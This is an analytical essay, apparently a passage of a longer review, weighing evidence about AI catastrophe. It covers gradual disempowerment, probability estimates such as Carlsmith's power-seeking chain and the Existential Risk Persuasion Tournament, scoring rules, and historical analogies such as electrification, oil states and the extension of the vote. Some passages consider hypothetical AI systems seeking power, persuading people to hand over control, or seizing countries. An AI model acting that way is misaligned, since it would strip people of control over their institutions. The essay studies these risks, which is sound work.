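If prosperity can hide the loss, bad news supports the argument but good news does not weaken it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar complaint about a different theory, the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They asked for testable predictions about earlier systems, not evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence, and called a theory without any such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". One reader objected that logic can reveal a danger before there is anything to observe. That is true, but when some steps in the reasoning are conjectures, people should check whatever they can.

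The theory of gradual disempowerment implies predictions that can be checked, although its proponents have done little to spell them out. If institutions serve people because they need those people, rights and services should erode first where that need falls first, even while total wealth grows. Governments that come to rely on revenue from AI should start to neglect schooling. If several countries automated most of their work and then spent decades extending rights and changing governments through elections, that would be strong evidence against the theory. But that test becomes possible only after the change the theory warns about, so it may come too late to be useful.

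Duvenaud is working on a partial solution. He and several others are training language models only on text written before a certain date, such as 1930, and asking them to predict later headlines. If a forecasting method works on the past, researchers can ask a current model the same questions about 2035. Success would show that the method can forecast ordinary history, but it would not show that the method can forecast a world where nobody needs human labour.

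### Whether people would respond in time

Davidson also objects that a slow danger gives people time to respond. A coup may be over before anyone can react, but people would understand gradual disempowerment much better once it had begun, and could use capable AI to help them deal with it. He would therefore leave most of the work on it for later. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues from sociology that Kulveit and his colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, so in their accounts society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks people may start fighting over AI before it has done any of the things they fear.

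Jedlička's charge is partly unfair. Kulveit and his colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and they argue that growing corporate wealth and influence could defeat the attempt, but they do not show that it would. Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours two more reasons for pessimism. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to stop it, as they did before the First World War. Governments may also keep the most capable AI for themselves and refuse citizens any system that could help them organise against the state. Yet he called good advice from AI the biggest reason for hope, and said it was not at all clear which side would win.

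Davidson tried to answer his own objection by imagining a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree to stop. Their lives would not be in danger, so they would have little selfish reason to act, and many would have adopted beliefs that made the change seem harmless. A country could not be sure that another's AI would keep a promise without inspecting how its developers had trained it, and none would permit that. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely.

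If Jedlička is right, there will be plenty of warning signs, because anyone can see a riot or an election fought over automation. Duvenaud's own story includes such signs, since he expects voters to keep backing politicians who promise human oversight, and the promises to fail each time. Wiblin remarked on the tension in a story where citizens lose power partly because they have become so good at making trouble. So people might well notice what was happening. The structural-risk theorists' better argument is that noticing may not be enough, but that argument is more about power and coordination than about evidence.

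### Duvenaud's estimate

In the same interview, recorded in August 2025, Wiblin asked Duvenaud how he would divide the chance of a bad outcome between sudden and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud instead gave a single figure for both, a 70 to 80 per cent chance of "doom" by 2100. By doom he means a world that has lost almost everything he values, even if people are still alive. He thinks the most likely course is some gradual loss of influence followed by a faster takeover or a failure to align AI. His main reason for the estimate is that competition has always forced living things to change beyond recognition or die.

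The figure is Duvenaud's judgment and does not come from a model. He called himself an amateur in history, economics and sociology, and invited experts in those fields to do better. His estimate also depends heavily on his values. He said it would be only 5 or 10 per cent if he thought it good for nature or competition to flourish without humans.

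## Whether probability estimates of AI catastrophe count as evidence

Duvenaud is one of many people who have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2120. Rose Hadshar, in a review written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists another estimate of 0.0005 per cent by the same year, which is 20,000 times lower. Ord's definition is broader, since it covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap. If such estimates are evidence, a government could act on them before anyone is harmed. Narayanan and Kapoor think they are too poorly founded to justify acting on them.

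### Three ways to justify a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. She can reason by induction from similar past cases or by deduction from a reliable model of how the world works. If she can do neither, she can state her own judgment and ask people to trust her record.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident by induction from a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as drivers of the same age in the same city. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which insurers can tolerate. For human extinction through AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps determine whether a superintelligent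 system is possible or whether people would lose control of it. They concede that forecasts of AI extinction differ from ordinary forecasts only in degree.

Even plentiful data may not make an estimate of extinction risk reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction within 50 years. But the death tolls of known attacks span only three orders of magnitude, and the extension adds another seven. If the curve bent slightly downwards, the true probability could be a thousand times lower.

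Deduction works for asteroids. Astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physics indicates how big an impact would darken the skies for long enough to ruin farming. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried something close to deduction by splitting the risk up to 2070 into six steps. Hadshar reports his probabilities for the first four:

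1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that can plan (65 per cent).
2. There are strong incentives to use them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but look attractive anyway (40 per cent).
4. Some of these systems then seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).

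Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of the first four all happening is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14 per cent. The last two steps, that the systems go on to disempower humanity and that this is an existential catastrophe, bring the total down to about 5 per cent. Separate estimates let a critic identify which step she disputes. But each number is a judgment, and if the first four were all half as large, the 14 per cent would fall to less than 1 per cent.

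Chains like this can also produce estimates that are too low. As titotal recounts, in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had imagined six stages and given Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each. He later acknowledged that the estimate was far too low. His most likely mistake was to ignore that a candidate strong enough to survive one stage was also likely to survive the next.

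The remaining reason to trust a probability estimate might be the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what we should think if someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced, without giving evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Few people would believe her, because skill at predicting elections is little reason to trust a forecast about aliens.

### The tournament

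Narayanan and Kapoor regard the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as the best forecasting exercise of its kind, and use it to show how little such exercises settle. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events within a year or two. Participants explained their forecasts in writing, debated them in teams and revised them over four stages, and the institute offered prizes for persuasive reasoning.

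The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecaster, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. The method has worked well on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. But it assumes that the best way to guess other people's answers is to look harder for the truth. If there is little evidence to find, a participant can do just as well by knowing the group's opinions.

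The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts gave between 0.25 and 12 per cent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less. Only 29 AI experts answered the question, according to Hadshar, and they may not have been typical. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the full report as saying that about 42 per cent of all the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that takes existential risk very seriously.

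Months of argument barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people seek confirmation of their existing beliefs when their forecasts won't be tested for a long time. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

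The wording of a question can change estimates by more than the difference between experts and superforecasters. In a related survey of 912 college graduates, the median answer for extinction from AI was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for a "1-in-X" chance. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Replying to a reader, an institute employee guessed that experts who had thought about the question beforehand were probably harder to sway.

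### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four such measures, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

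Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because research shows that trained forecasters do better than specialists. But the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the superforecasters did worse on AI, which weakens that advice. However, the four AI measures all depend on the pace of AI research, so together they provide little more evidence than one would, and faster progress does not by itself make AI more dangerous.

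A survey after the tournament helps show how much the surprise matters. The organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Even if the superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress, correcting that mistake would leave them well below the experts, so most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do.

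Accuracy on the 38 questions also did not show whom to trust about extinction. People who had done well on them were about as worried about long-term risks as people who had done badly, with all the correlations close to zero. This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasters' records better than their alien example does, because it comes from people who had made both kinds of forecast.

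### Forecaster F and forecaster G

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that a track record could never reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but the two differ on only about one question in a hundred, so their track records would be nearly the same.

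Forecasting competitions compare forecasters using scoring rules. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor find that F would need about 10⁸ questions to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score and about 10¹² with the Brier score, so they call the exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

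These enormous numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. By luck, F's questions may then turn out more or less predictably than G's, and this noise hides the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because they get identical scores on 99 questions in 100 however those questions turn out.

To see how much this helps, let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. On a question with a true probability *p* below ε, F's expected lead in the logarithmic score is

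*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)).

Averaged over all the questions, including those where the lead is zero, this comes to about ε²/4. The variance of F's lead on a single question is also about ε²/4. For F to be ahead with 95 per cent probability, the expected total lead after *N* questions must be 1.645 times its standard deviation:

*N* × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(*N* × ε²/4), so *N* ≈ 2.7 × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000.

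With the Brier score, the average lead is about ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, which makes *N* about 81,000. Telling F from G on shared questions therefore takes roughly 10⁵ forecasts.

Most of those questions are still useless because F and G agree on them, so someone who wanted to catch exaggerators would ask only about rare events. If every true probability is below 1 per cent, the average lead and the variance are both a hundred times larger, and *N* falls to about 1,100 with the logarithmic score and 800 with the Brier score.

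Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how anyone could choose between a forecaster who says 1 per cent and one who says 1 in a million. Suppose the first forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance. If her estimates are right, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so that outcome would suggest her estimates were too high.

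A forecaster's habit of exaggerating small risks can be detected in principle, but this would take far more questions than the tournament's 172. Detecting it in someone who never went below 0.1 per cent would take about ten times as many again. More importantly, a good record on earthquakes, bank failures and epidemics would show that a forecaster handles small probabilities well, but not that she understands AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about forecasters' records still holds, but it rests on the lack of similar cases and the long wait for answers.

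The calculation weakens their suspicion that scoring rules push estimates upwards. They say that forecasters risk little by overestimating a rare event but face an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if they rule out something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster would choose the high end of her range. Yet, as their footnote explains, she gets the best expected score by giving the average of that range. If she thinks it equally likely that the true chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 200. That is the right number for working out how much harm to expect, though it looks high to someone expecting a middling figure.

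### Speculative risk

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. In this scenario, a powerful AI system does terrible harm while pursuing a goal nobody intended. They call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and research could settle whether it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an asteroid called YR4. Early in 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course was already set, and the 2 per cent reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements. Further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with an analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent. That uncertainty comes mainly from events that have not happened yet, so more observation is unlikely to remove it.

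The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction is incoherent. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the chance of either a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe at 0 or 100 per cent. Both could also depend on facts that people do not yet know, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon. Forecasts of nuclear war vary widely too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The project accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but thinks the difference is one of degree.

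Narayanan and Kapoor said nearly the same about reference classes in 2024. The size of the spread still matters, since AI estimates that vary a hundredfold are much less useful to a government than estimates that vary tenfold. The larger problem is that "speculative" combines two separate doubts, whether the true risk might be zero and whether anyone has a sound way to estimate it. The asteroid YR4 was speculative by their definition, but astronomers had an excellent basis for the 2 per cent estimate. The AI estimates are weak because nobody has comparable measurements.

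In the YR4 case, astronomers could also settle the question years before the possible impact. Waiting for research is sensible when the answer will come before the last chance to act. Structural-risk theorists expect the decisive evidence about AI to come after that chance has passed.

The AI Futures Project's second reply is that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as though one were certain of being safe. This is right, whether or not the category is coherent, and it applies to anyone who concludes that the risk is low because the estimates are unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite conclude that. They want policies that would help across a wide range of possible risks, while placing the burden on those who want restrictions. But they also say that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, and by their own reasoning the figures may equally be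 vast underestimates.

### Growthers and base-raters

The AI Futures Project's main example comes from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when Tyler Cowen contrasted the "growthers", who feared the worst, with the "base-raters", who doubted it. Cowen did not know which side was wiser, though he admitted he was growing more concerned. He also gave a serious argument for the base-raters, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that people who start from historical frequencies often do better than experts.

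Predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions, for example that the virus would spread as well in other countries as it had in China. The project recalls that people therefore said there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic. It argues that they should have noticed the conditions for one were in place, since a dangerous virus was already past the point of containment in a world full of international travel. They should have acted on their best guess, even though something unforeseen might still have stopped the virus.

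The project anticipates the objection that it picked one alarm that came true and ignored others that didn't, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It replies that it recommends only using the best tools available and not treating doubt as safety. One example is enough to support that modest point, because a single failure refutes the view that an unproved danger can always wait.

One example is not enough to show how often such alarms deserve action. The project chose this one knowing how it ended, as anyone looking for an illustration would. A fair test would use a list of alarms drawn up before anyone knew the results, including alarms about comets as well as viruses.

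The growthers also had advantages that people worried about AI lack. They had new case counts every day and an understanding of contagion from many earlier epidemics. Someone who doubted them could wait a week and check the new counts. Nobody has a daily count for a slow loss of influence over institutions, and nobody has established how quickly the loss would grow or whether it would grow at all.

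### The case for giving a number

Anyone who advises a government about AI relies on some estimate of the danger, stated or not. When Narayanan and Kapoor discuss policy, they use the expressions "negligible" and "likely to increase", which are rough claims about probability. Different people take such words to mean very different things. If one adviser says 1 in a million and another says 10 per cent, they can see how far apart they are and ask each other what would change their minds. This discussion also helps to identify events that might come before a catastrophe, which may be more useful to an official than the final figure.

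Numerical estimates also let researchers track opinion over time, as Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

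The panel also provides some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that forecasters mostly keep the beliefs they arrived with. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity ranks 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that those who answered both times raised their ratings over nine months. Superforecasters went from an average of 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them. But far more news bears directly on AI's importance than on extinction.

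People can also agree about what to do while disagreeing about the odds. Hadshar reports that when the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the risk were 0.38 and 3 per cent. Estimates like these are weak evidence of the size of the risk, but better evidence that well-informed people who have argued about it at length have not ruled it out, which is a decent reason to pay for research. A government that wanted to ban something would need to show the public the reasoning behind the number, and the participants' reasoning was mostly conjecture.

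### Forecasts of slow harm

Most replies to Narayanan and Kapoor come from people who expect fast change, and most disputed forecasts concern mass death. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, and catastrophe as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. Gradual disempowerment could happen without either. Some participants gave low estimates because killing everyone would be logistically very hard and AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will exterminate humanity, but they don't bear on whether citizens will keep their influence over a state that runs on software.

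In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Since the question combined extinction with disempowerment, nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent belongs to each.

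Sceptics and worried forecasters are also closer together on longer-term harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe. But when the institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40. Severe harm meant a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction. That definition excludes people who are content but have lost all say in how they are governed, and forecasts over a thousand years cannot be scored in practice.

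Narayanan and Kapoor accept a role for forecasts of nearer events, including AI's effects on jobs and politics, if the question is precise. They agreed with a 96 per cent forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Precision matters just as much for slow risks. *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on AI replacing people in nearly all work, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) shows how much the forecast date for that depends on the question's wording. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median date was 2047 for AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

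More recent forecasts concern slow outcomes that people will be able to check. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected predictions about the US economy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, at least four of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today. The question does not cover whether those countries could become democracies again, so the result in 2040 will not show whether the loss is permanent.

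## What historical analogies can show

Forecasters disagree so widely about AI catastrophe partly because they have no past cases to count. Normal-technology authors and structural-risk theorists still argue from history. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the example of factories, which took decades to make good use of electricity. Kulveit and colleagues rely on governments that ignored their citizens once they could fund themselves with oil revenue, and on governments that offered schools and votes when they needed workers and soldiers. Kulveit has also pointed to kings who kept their titles after losing their power.

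It is easier to find a historical analogy than to check it. From 1899 to 1914, motors that drove individual tools and machines increased their share of the mechanical power in American factories by 26.2 per cent a year. From 1979 to 1997, computers increased their share of the work done by American business equipment by 26.4 per cent a year. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) calls the match striking but warns that such matches are more likely to be coincidences than signs of a common cause.

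An analogy is useful only if the same cause is at work in both cases, the cases don't differ in a way that would change the result, and the pattern also holds in cases that weren't chosen because they fit it. The last condition matters because there are so many historical cases that anyone with a theory can find one to support it.

### Electrification

Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. At the end of that decade, electric motors still provided less than 0.5 per cent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. By David's figures, electricity's share was about 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, and it passed 50 per cent only in the 1920s, when factory productivity surged. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this delay of nearly 40 years.

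In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines to suit the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the change from 1880 to 1930. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David, who explains that the change was slow because replacing plants that still worked was unprofitable and because architects and engineers had to learn how to design new ones for many different industries.

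David adds that a cost-saving technology raises productivity growth most only after half of production has switched to it. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the new method cuts costs by a fraction *g*, and a share *s* of production uses it. If the old cost was 1, the average cost is now 1 − *gs*, and productivity grows at the rate

*g* × (d*s*/d*t*) / (1 − *gs*).

If adoption follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, it rises fastest when half complete. Costs keep falling after that, so each further saving is a larger share of the remaining cost, and productivity growth peaks slightly later, at about 53 per cent adoption if the new method cuts costs by a fifth. Someone who watched only the productivity figures would see the strongest signal when the change was about half over, though someone who counted motors could have seen it coming decades earlier. This supports the structural-risk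 theorists' expectation that the usual economic statistics will give poor warning.

Some of the causes of the delay also apply to AI. Firms will have to reorganise their work, and much of what their employees know is not written down. But factory owners also delayed electrification because they did not want to scrap good buildings and steam engines, whereas firms that adopt AI seldom have to rebuild their premises. AI can also already write much of the software that a reorganised firm needs, while a dynamo could not help to redesign a factory. Both differences suggest that AI will spread faster than electricity did.

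The economist Jack Triplett similarly objected to David's comparison with computers because their prices had fallen much faster than electricity's. David replied that the price of electricity also fell quickly once the technology matured. In real terms, it fell by 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. In any case, he thought the pace depended mainly on how hard it was to change everything around the machine.

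David's analogy between electrification and computers is one of the few historical analogies borne out by events its author could not have selected. He published it in 1990, when economists could not understand why computers had done so little for productivity. Productivity growth picked up later in the decade and, as Pethokoukis says, David looked prescient. Yet David refused to treat the analogy as a forecast. He wrote that it could not be used to predict how fast computers would spread, because that depended on future business decisions and public policies. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright also rejected a purely technological explanation of the 1920s productivity surge, and contrasted American electrification with Britain's.

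Narayanan and Kapoor have good grounds for expecting reorganisation to slow AI adoption, but weaker grounds for expecting the reorganisation to take decades. Electrification is also no guide to what happens to people when institutions no longer need them, because electrified factories still needed workers.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, note that real wages in Britain stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose quickly. Wages did recover, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that societies can repair such harm, though many of those workers died before the 40 years were over. But the analogy may not extend to AI. Displaced weavers eventually found jobs in the new factories, whereas workers displaced by AI may have no equivalent source of jobs if Kulveit and his colleagues are right.

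### States that live on oil

Political scientists call a state that depends on income from oil or similar sources a rentier state. The political version of the "resource curse" is the claim that such income hinders democracy. If it does, governments that depend on taxes from AI might also stop listening to their citizens.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, analysed 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Exporters of other minerals showed the same pattern, but exporters of other commodities did not. Ross tested three explanations:

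- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support.
- They can pay for stronger security forces.
- Growth based on oil does not bring the social and cultural changes, such as wider education, that tend to lead to democracy.

Ross found at least limited support for all three. The first two could apply to a government funded by AI profits. The third is less of a worry for countries whose people are already educated.

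Comparing countries can mislead because they differ in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so a study comparing it with Denmark might wrongly attribute its monarchy to oil. Dictatorship could also cause oil dependence, since a badly run dictatorship may fail to develop other industries.

Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they measured the share of government revenue that came from oil and minerals and asked whether a country's politics changed as that share did. Their models used country fixed effects, which remove the influence of a country's unchanging characteristics. They found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.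 In the version published in 2011, they argue that the earlier studies covered too short a period and used methods that could not establish cause.

Other researchers have also failed to find the curse. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tested three measures of democracy and freedom and found that oil income per person had no robust long-run effect on any of them. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that the oil-rich countries of Latin America had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

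Andersen and Ross defended the link in a reply to Haber and Menaldo. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to hinder democracy only once governments took over the industry and its revenue. If they are right, an effect only a few decades old could be missed in two centuries of data. Their argument also fits the proposed cause, because oil can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government gets the revenue. But the theory works for only one period, and not very well in Latin America, so it is a weak basis for predictions about AI.

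Much of this research is about whether oil keeps dictatorships in power, whereas the worry about AI largely concerns established democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that Norway still taxes its workers, and that even the richest oil state needs human police, soldiers and officials. AI could remove the need for both the taxes and the people, so its effect might be much stronger than oil's. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on AI being different from oil, which makes oil states weaker evidence about AI.

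Irwin, Wu and Barez, who use the analogy, list Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Ross set out to explain why *high-income* Arab states had not become democratic. The correction helps the structural-risk theorists, because the milder version of gradual disempowerment predicts a similar outcome, in which citizens live comfortably but have little say in how their country is run.

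### How ordinary people got the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them because the elites feared revolution and could not make believable promises. A government can offer money to an angry crowd, but the crowd knows that the offer may lapse once people go home, while the vote is harder to take back.

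In an invented example, the poor could gain 40 a year by revolting, and a frightened elite will pay them 100 in any year when they can revolt. If they can revolt in eight years out of ten, the payments average 80 a year and they have no reason to do so. If they can revolt in only one year out of ten, the payments average 10, which is less than they would gain by revolting, so the elite must offer something that lasts. The theory therefore implies, surprisingly, that people should win lasting power where the threat of revolt is serious but rare.

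Later researchers have tested the theory on cases they had not chosen for their outcomes. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) studied the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, when English farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were replacing their winter work. They counted the riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency and found that voters who had seen riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, a year before the Great Reform Act. Paul Dower and colleagues (2018) studied the local assemblies that Russia created in the 1860s and found that peasants received less representation in districts where they had rebelled more often, as the theory implies.

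Fear of revolt does not explain every extension of the vote. Adam Przeworski (2009) examined suffrage around the world and concluded that poor men generally won the vote through unrest, whereas women generally won it when political parties expected to gain from their votes.

Kulveit and colleagues put more emphasis on states' need for their people than on states' fear of them. They cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes, labour and soldiers. They also suggest that investment in schools and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies two generations later. Britain greatly widened the vote in 1918, after four years of war, but imperial Russia conscripted millions of men and gave them very little say. A state that needs its people may also train them not to ask for rights. Agustina Paglayan,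 whose work on schools Kulveit and colleagues also cite, argues that rulers often built school systems after violent unrest to teach obedience.

This analogy has the best evidence of those the structural-risk theorists use. The same cause would apply directly to AI, because a government with automated police would have less to fear from a crowd. The main difference is that citizens of democracies already have the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, people want the vote because it still protects them after the crowd has dispersed. Democracy should therefore survive a period in which people could not revolt, but nobody knows whether it would survive if they could never revolt again.

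### How kings lost their power

In his exchange with Tom Davidson, Kulveit used the British monarchy to show that someone can keep a formal right after losing the power behind it. In the thirteenth century, officials collected customs duties for the king, who had a large say in setting them and could spend the money. Their successors work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in the rates or the spending. People might one day own the profits of an AI economy in much the same way.

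A reader of the exchange objected that kings lost their power through force or the fear of it, not through quiet drift. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed. James II tried again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted much tighter limits. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up the rest of their power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to kings who refused. The reader thought the nearest equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries violently and the others then surrendering, which is much closer to an open takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

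The objection is right about how kings lost their power. Kulveit's example shows only that a title can outlast the power behind it by centuries, not how that power is lost.

The same reader accepted that persuasion had played some part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and the kings and aristocrats who read them sometimes came to agree with them. If AI systems produced most of what people read, they might persuade people to hand over power. But the French court put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions because few people could write as wittily in its defence. People who wanted to keep control could use AI to make their own case just as entertaining.

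English landowners are a better example of quiet decline. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that the landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a very strong position. No revolution dispossessed them, so their decline is some evidence that owning most of a country's wealth is not enough to keep control when the economy changes quickly. But Millidge chose the case to make that point, and a fair test would include the landowners elsewhere who kept their power.

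Kulveit and his colleagues also compare the future of human culture with the present position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce remarkable art but have little influence over the states around them. In this case too, the lack of influence followed conquest.

### Who may argue from history

Narayanan and Kapoor seem inconsistent in their use of historical analogies. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they rejected past transformations as a guide to the risk of losing control of AI. But a year later, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they relied on them to argue that AI's effects will take decades.

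Their likely defence is in the 2024 essay, which accepts that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can provide "qualitative insights" and objects only to basing probabilities on them. They could add that many technologies have spread through economies, so there are cases to compare, whereas none has escaped human control and destroyed humanity. This defence is mostly convincing, but "decades" is a rough quantity, and much of their confidence that institutions will have time to adapt depends on it. Qualitatively, electrification shows only that reorganisation takes longer than enthusiasts expect.

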